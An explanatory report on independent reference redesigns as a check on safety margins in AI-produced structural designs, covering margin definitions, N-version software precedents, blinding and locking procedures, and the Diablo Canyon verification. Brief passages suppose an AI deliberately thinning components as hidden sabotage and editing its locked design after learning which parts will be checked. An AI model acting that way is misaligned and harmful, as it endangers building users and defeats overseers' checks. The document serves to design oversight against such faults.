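# Independent reference redesigns as a check on safety margins in AI-produced engineering designs

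## What is a safety margin, and what does an independent reference redesign check?

In an independent reference redesign, people or computer systems that have not seen an engineering design redesign some of its components from the same requirements. An assessor then compares how much reserve each version leaves. Here, the design being checked, called the submitted design, is produced by an AI system. It may satisfy every clause of the applicable code and still leave some components with less reserve than a careful engineer would, and the redesign is meant to find those components. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the method on AI-produced designs, so the evidence comes from studies of software written in several independent versions, second checks of engineering calculations, exercises in which several teams design the same thing, and measurements of how often AI models make the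 same errors.

### Demand, capacity and reserve

Demand is what a component has to withstand, such as a force, a stress or a bending moment. Capacity is the most it can withstand before it yields, buckles or breaks, calculated according to the code. The utilisation ratio is demand divided by capacity, so a component at 1.0 only just passes. The safety margin is capacity divided by demand, minus 1. A component with a demand of 100 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of ten tonnes, and a capacity of 120 kN has a utilisation ratio of 0.83 and a safety margin of 0.20.

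Both figures are design values, so they already include the code's own reserve. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) includes this reserve as a factor of safety in its formula for the margin, which is the allowable load divided by the product of the limit load and the factor of safety, minus 1. The limit load is the greatest load that engineers expect the structure to meet in its service life. With a factor of 1.5, a limit load of 66.7 kN becomes a demand of 100 kN. A component with a margin of zero therefore has exactly the reserve that the code requires, and is not about to break in ordinary use.

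"Factor of safety" can mean either the minimum that a code requires, which Autodesk's *Safety factor terminology* calls the design factor, or the ratio that a finished part achieves. The component above has a design factor of 1.5 and an achieved factor of 1.8. Definitions of margin also vary. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that design buildings, divides the gap between demand and limit by the limit, which would make the component's margin 0.17 instead of 0.20. Two designers' margins are therefore comparable only if both were calculated with the same formula.

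Aircraft are required to withstand more than the greatest expected load partly for historical reasons. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the safety factor of 1.5 to US Air Corps requirements of the early 1930s. The value had no single origin, but it was kept because aircraft built to roughly that factor were flying safely. They say it covers service loads above the limit load, deflections under those loads that could endanger the vehicle, and parts made within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed. Service loads do sometimes exceed the limit load. In 1979, a Boeing 727 over Michigan rolled into a spiral dive, lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, and landed with heavy structural damage and no deaths.

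Their list of what the factor does not cover is more relevant to thin components. It includes mistakes in the structural analysis, poor design practice, statistical variation in material strength (which engineers handle separately, through the strength values they adopt) and manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes. Zipay and his co-authors regard it as luck if spare strength saves a part from such an error. Some standards include separate factors for other uncertainties. The European space standard (ECSS, 2019) defines one for how well the mathematical models represent the structure and another for how mature the design is when the project begins.

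These rules apply to aerospace. Building codes divide the reserve differently, often with separate factors for loads and materials, but their values are also minimums. NASA describes its own factors as minimum acceptable values unless a risk assessment justifies lower ones. How far a given component should exceed the minimum is mostly a matter of judgement.

### Thinned components and overstated margins

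The example is an invented structure with 400 components. Each has a demand of 100 kN, and an honest design gives each a capacity of 120 kN. The submitted design cuts the capacity of ten components by 15 percent, to 102 kN. Their margin falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and their utilisation ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.98, but all ten still pass. They should also survive a load test such as the prototype test in NASA's standard, which has to show that an article will not fail at its ultimate design load, here 100 kN.

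The ten components all meet the code, but their lost margin matters when something goes slightly off plan. If a late change to the building raises the demand by 5 percent, an honestly designed component still has a margin of 0.14, while one of the ten drops to minus 0.03 and starts to use up reserve that the code had set aside for other things. A fabrication error that reduces capacity by 5 percent has about the same effect.

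Each of the ten is a thinned component, meaning it has less reserve than sound practice would give it, but the calculation reports its margin correctly. An overstated margin is a different fault, in which the margin looks adequate only because the calculation overstates the capacity or understates the demand. For example, a calculation might treat one end of a slender strut as rigidly fixed when the drawing shows a pin at both ends. Fixing one end roughly doubles the strut's buckling load, so a reported capacity of 120 kN would really be about 60 kN. The reported margin would be 0.20, but the true margin would be about minus 0.4, so the strut would fail the code.

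In a structure as uniform as the example, anyone could find the ten thinned components by sorting the list of margins. In real structures, margins vary even when the design is honest, because steel sections come in fixed sizes, deflection governs some beams before strength does, and a fabricator may prefer forty identical members to forty in six sizes. A margin of 0.02 may therefore be good engineering in a particular place. To call a component thinned, an assessor needs some idea of the margin it should have had, and the submitted documents do not provide that.

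### What AI systems design in 2026

AI systems now do real engineering design work, with uneven results. Jiang and colleagues scored several agents on 130 buildings from a benchmark of 3,577. Their own agent, which relies on a physics engine to judge each design, passed the static code checks in 77 to 91 percent of answers, depending on the language model behind it. Fewer than half of its answers passed once the team added earthquake and wind records that the agent had never seen and a check on buildable proportions. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes feeding the results of finite-element analysis (numerical stress analysis) back to the design agents, which raised compliance on 44 beams, trusses and frames from 56.8 to 98.6 percent. In *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues,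 2026), agents with specialised engineering skills completed 82.9 percent of attempts at routine structural-analysis tasks, against 22.0 percent with generic skills. *Can AI Co-Design Structures?* (Block, 2026) describes an agent that turns written prompts into editable structural models, and calls the results preliminary. Outside structural engineering, Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo* relays OpenAI's account of two employees who had its model GPT-6 Astra design a small voice-operated device in under a week; at the production stage, some tolerances proved unworkable and some assembly details were missing. Checking is also starting to shift to AI. According to *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* (Chakraborty, 2026), the contractors MAIRE and Fluor are developing AI tools for compliance checks on piping diagrams and for reviews of 3D models.

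None of this work was designed to measure thinning, but it suggests how thinning could happen unintentionally. *Vibe Building* describes the ideal design as the one that uses the least concrete among those that pass. For a given layout, its agent searches square columns from 0.30 to 2.50 metres wide, in 50-millimetre steps, for the smallest that passes. The search uses only the sign of the margin, not its size, so a design with a margin of 0.02 is as acceptable as one with 0.20, and cheaper. Luo and colleagues report using about 5.8 percent less material once their loop was running, although their rules also forbid smaller sections whenever a safety score drops below 75. That saving may have come entirely from removing waste. Neither team compared its margins with those experienced engineers would have left, so we don't know how much thinning such systems produce. Deliberate thinning is also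 worth considering, because sabotage is unusually hard to notice when every reported number is true. There appears to be no documented case of an AI system doing this.

### Reading, recalculating and redesigning

The simplest check is to read the calculations. The checker follows the designer's argument and looks at whether the loads are right, the cited clause applies and the arithmetic is correct. This is quick, but it depends on what the designer chose to show, and calculations that look orderly can still describe the wrong structure. Qin and colleagues found that agents with generic skills produced a structural model that passed the basic check in 87.0 percent of attempts, but matched the reference structure closely in only 25.0 percent of attempts.

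In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the physics engine with a language-model judge that was given the brief, the code limits and the design parameters but no analysis results. Of the designs it accepted, 58.43 percent broke the code. With a stronger, separate judge, the figure was only slightly lower, at 56.94 percent. These results show that a reader can establish little from a description of the design alone. They are not error rates for ordinary checking, because a human engineer with a full set of calculations has far more information, and because the 60 test buildings included nearly all of those the agent had failed on in the main run.

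Independent recalculation goes further, because a second engineer analyses the submitted component as drawn, using a separate model and preferably separate software. Luo and colleagues used a similar method to test their analysis engine. They built independent models of trusses, frames and continuous beams in the commercial package ANSYS and required the results to agree within 2 to 3 percent. Checking software on standard cases is easier than checking a finished design, but the principle is the same. Recalculation immediately exposes the error in the pinned strut, because the second analysis gives about 60 kN where the first gave 120 kN.

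For a thinned component, the second analysis returns 102 kN, the same as the first. A more careful check gives more support to the submitted figure. However, a margin of 0.02 is no larger than the disagreement that Luo and colleagues tolerate between two solvers, so a recalculation might find that the component narrowly passes or narrowly fails. Even then, the checker would only have confirmed that the component is close to its limit, as the submitted calculation already showed, and would not have found an error.

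A redesign starts from the requirements instead of the drawing. A reference designer who has never seen the submitted component, working to the same 100 kN, might produce one with a capacity of 118 kN. The assessor can then compare the reference margin of 0.18 with the submitted margin of 0.02. The main reason to pay for a redesign is that it provides this reference margin. Reading and recalculation cannot provide it, because they take the submitted component as given and check only whether it passes.

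Before using a reference redesign, the assessor must recalculate the submitted component's true margin. The faulty strut's reported margin is 0.20, and the reference margin might also be 0.20, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault. The reference is one competent designer's judgement rather than the correct answer, and a second designer would have arrived at a different margin. The assessor can therefore interpret a gap of 0.16 only by comparing it with how much margins vary between competent designers working honestly.

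### The precedent in software

It is an established idea in software to have separate teams solve the same problem so that their answers can expose each other's mistakes. In the classic statement of the idea, *N-version programming* (Chen and Avizienis, 1978), several teams write a program to one specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a voting mechanism picks the output. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues) traces the underlying idea to nineteenth-century writing on Charles Babbage's mechanical computers and describes two modern descendants. The rail traffic control system at Rome's Termini station has three sections, with software written by different teams in different languages, and takes a majority vote. Each flight-control computer on the Airbus A320 uses a pair of programs. One drives the control surfaces while the other computes the same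 commands, and if the two diverge, the computer's output is cut off.

A reference redesign is more like the Airbus pair. Two versions can't form a majority, so a disagreement shows only that somebody should investigate. This doesn't make a pair worse at catching faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares a pair with a voting trio. Let p be the chance that a version is free of faults. The trio has a fault-free majority with probability p²(3 − 2p), whereas a pair that stops on any disagreement is unsafe only when both versions are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)². At p = 0.9, the trio has a fault-free majority 97 percent of the time and the pair is safe 99 percent of the time. These figures depend on faults occurring independently, but in experiments that Bishop reviews, programmers who worked separately tended to make similar mistakes.

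The analogy between N-version software and reference redesign is loose in two other ways. First, N-version software compares outputs throughout its working life, on whatever inputs arrive. Designers compare once, before anyone builds, and only for the components they chose to redesign, so the comparison won't catch a thinned component outside that selection. This is closer to back-to-back testing, in which software developers run the versions against each other and study the differences. Second, programs are easier to compare. Two correct versions given the same input should return the same result to within rounding, but two sound designs for the same 100 kN load can have capacities of 115 and 125 kN.

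## How is a reference redesign carried out and compared with the submitted design?

No published standard appears to set out a procedure for reference redesigns. The closest precedents are highway authorities' rules for having a second team check a bridge design, and the protocols of the N-version software experiments. The steps below draw on both.

1. The client and an assessor fix the requirements in writing.
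2. The assessor locks the submitted design, so that nobody can change it.
3. The assessor draws the components to redesign.
4. A coordinator briefs the reference team, which does not see the submission.
5. The reference team designs the components and locks its own work.
6. The assessor evaluates both designs by both teams' methods.
7. The assessor compares the margins.
8. The assessor traces each large difference to its cause.
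9. If a difference stays unexplained, the assessor widens the check to more components.

### Fixing the requirements and locking the design

When the requirements leave a choice open, two designers may choose differently, and the assessor will later see the result as a difference in margin. Bridge engineers already have a way to settle such choices before a check begins. Under National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a set of British rules since replaced by a newer version, the designer records every agreed criterion in a document called an Approval in Principle. The designer, the checker and the approving authority all sign it. Any later deviation invalidates the approval until the authority agrees to a revision.

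A redesign needs a fuller document than a check does, because the reference designer has to choose each component instead of examining an existing one. The document should also give the steel sections on offer, the space available, the deflection limits, any allowance for corrosion and the number of different member sizes the fabricator will accept. If it omits the number of sizes, the reference team will size every member individually, and some sensible repetition in the submitted design will look like a pattern of odd margins.

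Questions about the specification will still come up. In the better-run N-version experiments, as Bishop describes them, a coordinator sent each correction of the specification to every team and then confirmed that the team had acted on it. One NASA experiment produced an average of 150 questions per team, and a later one produced 11. In a reference redesign, only the redesign team can act on a correction, because the submitted design is locked. If an answer raised the corrosion allowance, for example, the submitted component would look too thin against a requirement its designer never had. The assessor would then have to judge both designs against the original requirement or leave the component out of the comparison.

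The assessor locks the submission by copying the drawings, calculations, analysis files and software versions, and recording a cryptographic hash of each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents). This has to happen before the draw that selects components for redesign, because an AI system that could still edit its design after learning which components were selected could restore their margins and leave the rest thin. The system should not be able to predict the draw either, which is one reason to make part of the selection random.

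### Briefing the reference team blind

Existing rules let the checker see the design but not the designer's calculations. Under *Independent Analysis*, the Texas transport department's (TxDOT) rule for complex or exotic structures, a licensed engineer determines whether the original plans comply, working without the original calculations and using different software where available. National Highways also forbids the designer and checker to exchange calculation sheets, but lets them consult each other to make sure their results are comparable. Both rules describe independent recalculation, and they are sensible for that purpose because nobody can analyse a component without seeing it.

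The reference designer must not see the submitted design. Someone who knows that the submitted column is 300 mm wide will probably start from that width and end up near it. Conversations about whether results are "comparable" would have the same effect. The briefing can also reveal the column's size through the sizes of neighbouring members, the gap left for the column in the architect's drawing, or a self-weight figure in the table of loads. The coordinator can replace such details with limits ("no wider than 450 mm"), and is less likely to reveal something by accident if they have not seen the submission either.

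Engineers who know that their design will serve only as a safety benchmark and will never be built have little reason to economise, so their margins may be larger than sound practice requires. Giving the reference team an ordinary commercial brief, with a cost target and a request for a design they would be content to see built, should reduce this effect, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

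How separate the team should be depends on what is at stake. National Highways uses a graded scale, in which the checker for the simplest structures may be another engineer from the design team. The next grade requires an independent team, which may be from the same organisation, and the highest requires a separate organisation that the approving authority has accepted. A reference redesign of an important component belongs in the highest grade, because the usefulness of the reference margin depends on nobody having influenced it.

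### The interface problem

The demand on a component depends on the rest of the structure, so the reference team needs either the loads or the means to calculate them. Copying the loads from the submitted model takes less work, but the comparison then can't reveal errors in those loads. Suppose the model gives a demand of 100 kN on a column when the correct figure is 118 kN. The submitted column has a capacity of 120 kN, and so does the reference column, because its designer also used the 100 kN figure. Both margins are calculated as 0.20, so the comparison shows no discrepancy, although the true margin of each is about 0.02.

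*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) documents a failure of this kind in a data pipeline that compared two public catalogues of satellites. Two programs calculated the same seven counts, one in Python from the source files and the other by querying a graph database that a script had built from those files. The programs agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The largest error was in the number of objects whose status differed between the catalogues, which was 932 in both programs and 220 in a later check. Both programs relied on the same list of status codes and treated any code missing from it as "still in orbit", so a spacecraft whose record ended when it docked with another was counted as never having come down. In a reference redesign, loads copied from the submitted model would be a shared input like that list. Rovai points out that a single incident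 can't show how often this happens, but in any field, two correct calculations will agree if they start from the same wrong premise.

Bridge design teams normally pass loads to one another. When one team designs the deck and another the foundations, National Highways requires the deck team to give its loads to the foundation team and record them. It also requires a single organisation to be responsible for the whole structure, so that nobody designs an element in isolation. The independent checker then analyses the structure with separate models and can catch a wrong load. A team that redesigns ten components out of 400 has no separate model of the whole design unless somebody builds one.

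In a simple truss, the applied loads and the geometry determine the force in every member. In most building frames, the forces also depend on the members' relative stiffness, and hence on their sizes. To find the force in one column, the reference team would need the sizes of the other members. It could take them from the submission, which ends the blinding, or choose them itself, which means designing the whole frame. Changing a member's size also changes the load it carries. If two identical struts share 200 kN through a rigid cap that stays level, each takes 100 kN. If the reference designer gives one strut 18 percent more steel, its share rises to 200 × 1.18 / 2.18, or about 108 kN, so part of its extra capacity goes to carrying load that was previously on the other strut.

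A workable compromise is to derive some loads afresh and treat the others according to how they arise. The loads that enter the structure from outside (its own weight, people and equipment, wind, snow and earthquakes) should always be derived independently, as should their combinations under the code. They come from the site and the code, so deriving them requires no knowledge of the submitted sizes beyond a rough allowance for weight. A clause in Law Insider's *Analytical Check Sample Clauses*, a collection of contract wording, requires a checker of critical members to establish loading intensities separately, along with geometry, material properties, member properties and boundary conditions.

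For each component drawn, somebody should then make a rough estimate of the load that reaches it. A post that supports 10 square metres of floor, at a design load of 10 kN per square metre, carries about 100 kN, and a submitted figure of 60 kN would need explaining. But rough estimates catch only large errors. A uniformly loaded beam that runs continuously over three equally spaced supports puts 25 percent more load on the middle one than its share of the floor area suggests, so an estimate based on floor area could easily miss an understatement of 15 percent.

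Where stiffness or vibration governs the demand, a full independent analysis is necessary. The assessor can assign this to an analyst outside the reference team, who models the structure with the submitted sizes and passes on only the resulting forces. The reference designers then never see the submitted sizes, and one model supplies the loads for every component in the draw. For the comparison, the assessor should hold the demand fixed, at 100 kN in the example, and note separately any load that a redesigned component would attract.

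### The cross-evaluation table

Once both designs are locked, the assessor evaluates each one by both methods. A method consists of the analysis model, the software and the interpretation of the design code used to calculate a capacity from a drawing. The table gives invented results, in kN, for two components that each face a demand of 100 kN.

| Component | Design | Capacity by submitted method | Capacity by reference method | Ratio of methods |
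|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinned component | Submitted | 102 | 101 | 1.01 |
| Thinned component | Reference | 119 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Overstated margin | Submitted | 120 | 102 | 1.18 |
| Overstated margin | Reference | 140 | 119 | 1.18 |

For the thinned component, the methods agree to within 1 percent on each design, so the calculations are probably sound and the difference between the designs is probably real. The reference has 17 to 19 percent more capacity, whichever method the assessor uses.

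With the overstated margin, the submitted method gives 18 percent more capacity than the reference method for both designs. An assessor who compared each team's figure for its own design would see 120 kN and 119 kN and find nothing wrong. By the reference method, the submitted component has a capacity of only 102 kN, so it is about as weak as the thinned one, although its documents state a higher capacity.

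The assessor can't tell from these numbers which method is right. If the reference method is too pessimistic, the submitted component really does have a capacity of 120 kN and the reference team has overdesigned. Deciding between the methods takes outside evidence, such as test results, a worked example from the code or a look at the drawing. The ratios do narrow down the possible causes of the disagreement. If one team applied a reduction factor of 0.85 and the other left it out, the table would show exactly this pattern, because the factor scales every capacity equally. An error that depends on the component's shape would produce a different pattern. For example, falsely assuming a fixed end overstates the capacity of a slender strut but hardly changes that of a stocky strut, which yields before it can buckle. If the reference designer had chosen a stocky strut, the methods would disagree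 on the submitted design but agree on the reference design.

To fill in the table, the assessor has to run the submitted method on a component it was not written for, which requires working files, not just printed results. The assessor should run the method directly instead of asking the AI system that produced the submission, to be sure it is the same method that gave the submitted figure. Where an analyst has recalculated the loads, the assessor can distinguish an understated load from an overstated capacity by making a second table of the same form, with demands in place of capacities.

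### Comparing margins instead of passes

The comparison needs to cover more than whether both designs pass. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) explains why. Computers calculate to finite precision, so two correct programs can get slightly different values for the same quantity. If each program then compares its value with a threshold to make a decision, the two values may fall on opposite sides. The programs can then produce completely different outputs, and a voting system may find no majority even though no version has failed.

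Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) report an example in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had AI coding agents write a missile-defence program from a specification used in a well-known 1986 experiment. Two of its conditions involve an angle close to a straight line. Their reference program measured the interior angle and checked it against a threshold slightly below 180 degrees, while programs from one Gemini model measured the angle on the other side and checked it against a threshold slightly above 180 degrees. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification called for a tolerance that scales with the numbers being compared, so the answers differed in very close cases. Ron and colleagues counted these cases as failures, but traced them to an ambiguity in the specification.

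Assessors should compare the safety margins of the two designs, not just whether each passes, because engineering calculations are far less precise than computer arithmetic. Suppose a component of the example structure has to carry 100 kN. If one method gives it a capacity of 101 kN and another gives 99 kN, one result passes and the other fails, although they differ by only 2 percent. If the submitted capacity is 102 kN and the reference capacity is 120 kN, both pass, but the margins are 0.02 and 0.20. An assessor who compared only the verdicts would investigate the trivial difference in the first case and miss the important one in the second. The comparison of margins should include some allowance for how much competent designers' results differ anyway.

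Thresholds in the design process can turn a tiny difference in calculation into a large difference in margin. The agent that Jiang and colleagues built chooses square columns in 50 mm steps. If a 300 mm column just passes one designer's calculation and just fails the other's, the second designer moves up to a 350 mm column with 36 percent more cross-sectional area, even though neither has made a mistake. N-version systems deal with this by having the versions vote on intermediate results at what Bishop calls cross-check points, but he warns that these points constrain the programmers and could reduce the diversity that justifies having several versions. A less restrictive remedy for a redesign is for each designer to record the capacity the component needed before rounding up to an available size, and for the assessor to compare that figure as well as the final one.

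### Explaining differences and widening the check

Since the reference is one designer's judgement, a difference may come from the reference design, the submission or the requirements. The software experiments suggest checking all three. In one project that Bishop describes, the team analysed all three programs whenever their results differed, and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, and they found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may partly explain the gap, though the programs were different and the first project also retested after each repair. Cross-checks in the first project also revealed a fault shared by programs that the team had considered perfect. An incorrect acceptance test had caused it.

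An explanation should account for the full size of a difference, which the assessor can test by changing one assumption at a time. The reference method gives 101 kN for the thinned component and 120 kN for its reference, a difference of 19 kN. Suppose the reference designer allowed for corrosion, which accounts for 6 kN, and matched the neighbouring members to simplify fabrication, which accounts for another 8 kN. The remaining 5 kN is unexplained. If the requirements called for a corrosion allowance, the 6 kN is also evidence of a fault in the submission. When assumptions interact, the split can depend on the order of the changes, so the assessor should try more than one order.

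Assessors can easily be too generous at this stage. Rovai first reported 769 of the disputed satellites as unexplained, but sorting them into groups explained most of them. In 640 cases, one catalogue recorded a landing or impact and the other recorded a docking or other change of phase. A similar table for the corrected count contained 44 suspicious cases. He read it as confirmation that the correction had worked, but 42 of the cases later proved to be errors. Assessors can guard against such mistakes by writing down beforehand what they will accept as an explanation. They should not accept "engineering judgement" unless the designer can say what the judgement was about.

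TxDOT requires the comparison to be documented and any issues resolved. Under the National Highways rules, a disagreement that the designer and checker can't settle goes to the approving authority immediately. How the assessor then widens the check depends on the fault. An overstated margin suggests a problem with the method used to calculate it, so the assessor can recalculate every component that relied on that method without designing anything new. If a component was thinned and there is no good reason for its lost capacity, more redesigns are needed, beginning with components of the same type or on the same load path. One error at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California similarly led to a much wider review in the early 1980s.

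### Human and AI reference designers

People or AI systems could carry out the redesign. Nobody appears to have compared the two on the same engineering components, so the case for each rests on evidence from software and on how engineers already work.

AI can produce reference designs faster than people can. Ron and colleagues obtained programs from 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Recruiting people for the same task would have been a very large exercise. However, only 48 of the programs passed a screen of 200 test cases, and 12 combinations produced no usable program. Structural agents have their own weaknesses, such as producing models that pass a basic check but describe the wrong structure, so an AI reference design needs its own recalculation before anyone uses its margin to judge the submitted design.

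Blinding is easier to enforce with an AI reference designer than with a human one, but it is also easier to break. An engineer who has glimpsed the submission can't forget it, and engineers on related projects talk to each other. An AI system can start a fresh session with a known set of files, and a log can record which ones it opened. But a system with access to a shared folder or the internet may find the submission on its own. Any exposure seems to matter a great deal. Rovai showed three language models the faulty code for the disputed-satellite count and asked for an independent second check. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 gave the same wrong count, as did 29 of 30 when the request included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes. This was one fault in one pipeline, and it is more natural for a programmer to copy a definition than the size of a beam. The result is still a good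 reason to give an AI reference designer nothing from the submission.

Accountability is a reason to have a person carry out the reference redesign. The signatories to a National Highways certificate must have authority from their organisation, competence in the field and appropriate qualifications, and TxDOT asks for a licensed engineer. An AI system meets none of these conditions. Accountability matters even though nobody will build the reference design, since an assessor who clears a submission because the reference agreed with it is relying on that reference. A named engineer would therefore have to answer for it. The British rules already make the checker responsible for the applicability and accuracy of every computer program used in the check, and that rule could also cover an AI designer.

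The choice of tools deserves more thought than it usually gets. If both sides use the same solver, they share its errors, which is presumably why TxDOT asks for different software. A reference team without an optimiser will leave more margin because it can't trim as finely, which will make the submission look thin by comparison. But a team with an optimiser that searches for the smallest passing size may trim exactly where the submitting system did. It is probably fairest to give both sides the same design code, the same catalogue of sections and design aids of similar power, but different analysis engines.

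### Records that make a difference traceable

For every component, each designer should record the governing load and load combination, the end conditions and buckling length, the material strength, the edition and clause of the code, the required capacity before rounding, and the reason for the chosen size. An assessor who finds a gap of 19 kN can then compare the two lists to find where they differ. Without them, the assessor would have to reconstruct a designer's reasoning months later. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation model design and check certificate* partly meets this need, since the checking engineer confirms on it that the data are complete and appropriate and that the methods suit the problem. But that confirmation does not record which assumptions the designer made.

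When the designer is an AI system, the record needs extra entries. Ron and colleagues logged the exact agent, model and programming language behind every program, which later allowed them to sort failures by source. A reference redesign should also record the full instructions, the files the system could access, its tool use and every attempt, including discarded ones. If an operator runs a system five times and keeps the most economical result, the margin the assessor sees depends as much on the operator's choice as on the system.

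The file should also contain the briefing pack, every question and answer, the hashes of both locked designs and a record of how the draw took place. It should list everything that the two sides had in common. Rovai found that the definitions his two programs both imported from one module were exactly the ones that comparing the programs could not test. In a redesign, the list might include the loads from the submitted model, the soil report, a table of steel strengths and a software library used by two differently named analysis packages. An error in any of these would affect both designs alike, so each needs a separate check against its original source.

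## What have independent design checks found in practice?

The closest well-documented precedent for a reference redesign is the Independent Design Verification Program at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. Starting in late 1981, engineers from outside firms checked the plant's earthquake resistance and some of its safety systems. They recalculated components as drawn or as built but designed nothing new, so their work is only indirect evidence about redesign.

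### How the Diablo Canyon check began

Diablo Canyon has two reactor units with mirror-image layouts. On 22 September 1981, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), to load fuel in Unit 1 and test it at low power, according to the commission's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983). Six days later, PG&E reported that the seismic analysis of some Unit 1 equipment and piping had relied on a drawing of Unit 2. Inspectors then found serious weaknesses in PG&E's quality control of design work, particularly work by outside seismic contractors. On 19 November, the commission suspended the licence and ordered an independent check.

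PG&E proposed the firms, and the commission approved them. Teledyne Engineering Services managed the programme, Robert L. Cloud and Associates checked the seismic design, and two other firms covered quality assurance and the non-seismic systems. The commission's chairman put competence first among the selection criteria, but also ruled out anyone who had been involved in the work under review.

That kind of separation is hard to achieve in a specialised industry. The leaders of the four firms later gave testimony, which is attached to *Diablo Canyon License Suspension* (1983), a paper by Zerbe, the head of the commission's policy evaluation office. They said PG&E had identified 61 contractors that had at some time provided safety-related services for the plant. Teledyne and Cloud were among the 61, and the programme excluded them from its review because they were conducting it. The commission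 knew about this exclusion when it approved the plans.

The verifiers at Diablo Canyon were expected to be independent in their finances, history and professional judgement, but they could see the original design. They started from PG&E's drawings, specifications and calculations, asked the company for more when they needed it, and visited the plant. To limit PG&E's influence, they had to document their contacts with the company and open their substantive meetings to the other parties in the licensing case. Commission staff thought the company's side might have put its views improperly at one meeting in June 1983, but concluded that the verifiers had not been swayed. These safeguards suit a recalculation, but they would not prevent a reference designer from seeing the original design.

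### What the piping analyses revealed

Cloud's engineers chose ten piping models from various safety systems and parts of the plant. They walked along each pipe and compared its size, valves and supports with the drawings. Then they built their own computer model of each pipe and calculated its response to the Hosgri earthquake, a postulated magnitude 7.5 event that PG&E had been required to consider in the late 1970s. They compared the results with the permitted limits and the original design analysis.

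If a seismic stress or support load differed from the original by more than 15 percent, the reviewers looked for the cause. They made their own model more like PG&E's step by step, until the two results roughly agreed or they could explain the difference.

The first results appeared in the Independent Design Verification Program's *Interim Technical Report on Additional Verification and Additional Sampling* (1982). It gives the number of completed piping analyses as seven in one place and ten in another, but the commission's 1983 evaluation covers the results of all ten. By June 1982 the verifiers had found two cases of overstress, where the calculated stress exceeded the permitted limit. In one, the drawing wrongly recorded a support that held the pipe in only one direction. In the other, the original analysis had left out the off-centre weight of a remotely operated valve. About 30 further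 reports concerned differences between the drawings and the plant as built.

In both overstress cases, the original calculation overstated the margin, showing a component within its limits because it used the wrong support or the wrong weight. The 30 or so field discrepancies are less relevant to an AI-produced design that nobody has built yet. However, the same kind of mismatch can arise between the drawing an AI system produces and the model it analyses, and a recalculation from the drawing would also catch it.

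The 15 percent threshold was a sensible allowance for differences between two computer models, but it limited what the verifiers followed up, and the loss of most of a margin could go uninvestigated. Suppose a component of the example structure has a capacity of 120 kN and a reported demand of 100 kN, but the second analysis gives a demand of 114 kN. If the second analysis is correct, the margin is about 0.05 instead of 0.20. Under the Diablo Canyon rule, the 14 percent difference would not by itself have prompted a search for the cause, and the component would still have been within its limit.

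### When two calculations agree, and when they don't

In one of the ten analyses, the verifiers' pipe stresses were within 8 percent of PG&E's, but the loads on the pipe's supports differed by more than 15 percent. The two sides had used different computer programs, ADLPIPE and PIPESD. When the verifiers ran PG&E's model on ADLPIPE, the support loads agreed to within 3 percent. This suggested that the software had caused the difference, but as of June 1982 that had not been confirmed. The verifiers proposed to document how each program calculated support loads and to test both on simple cases.

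Running one side's model through the other side's software was in effect a small cross-evaluation, and it separated a difference in modelling from a difference in method. It also showed that agreement on one quantity is weak evidence of agreement on another. Comparing only the pipe stresses would have missed the difference in the supports, which are separate components with their own margins.

Thinking about the method itself also led the verifiers to worry about an error that comparing results might not reveal. Both their analyses and the standard practice at the plant calculated a pipe's response by adding up its modes of vibration. Cloud's engineers counted the first ten modes or all those below 33 cycles per second, whichever gave more. Very stiff parts of a pipe hardly vibrate at those frequencies, but a heavy valve on such a part still pushes on its support when the building moves.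 The usual calculation could miss some of that load. If both sides had left it out, their support loads could have agreed closely and still been too low. The Independent Design Verification Program therefore recommended a more detailed look at one or more of the ten piping models, although no comparison of results had prompted the concern.

Repeating an analysis gave even less protection when the inputs stayed the same. A contractor analysed the auxiliary and fuel-handling building three times, in January 1971, June 1977 and October 1979. All three analyses used the same building properties, which PG&E had worked out from the layout in 1970. After 1970, builders added ventilation structures and cross-bracing and slotted some of the joints. Cloud's engineers recalculated the properties from drawings they had checked against the building in 1982, and the new values alone explained many of the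 differences they found.

Earthquake loads on equipment were another problem. Engineers normally take these loads from a floor response spectrum, a curve that gives the strongest acceleration that equipment of each natural frequency would experience on a particular floor. The verifiers found that some design analyses had used preliminary or incorrect spectra, and that some areas of the plant had no spectrum. Neither PG&E nor its contractor had kept a controlled set of spectra, so a second analyst who asked PG&E for one could have received the same wrong one. Checking the loads required modeling the building again, which Cloud's firm was doing for the auxiliary building and Brookhaven National Laboratory did for part of the containment.

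Brookhaven's new model of the steel structure inside the containment led it to question how the original analysis had represented masses and joints, among other things. It then used vertical spectra from its own model to analyse two piping systems. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the stresses in both were within the limits except at one point, where the excess was insignificant. Both systems had been designed for different spectra but had enough reserve to absorb the change in assumed shaking. A thinned pipe with a margin of 0.02 would have been much less likely to absorb it.

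### What counted as an error

The verifiers opened a numbered file for each concern. If it proved valid, they gave it a class, as defined in an attachment to the interim report:

- Class A: a design criterion or operating limit was exceeded, and the plant or its operating procedures had to change.
- Class B: a criterion or limit was exceeded, but more realistic calculations or a new test could resolve the problem.
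- Class C: the engineering or installation was incorrect, but no criterion or limit was exceeded.
- Class D: the error did not affect safety-related equipment.

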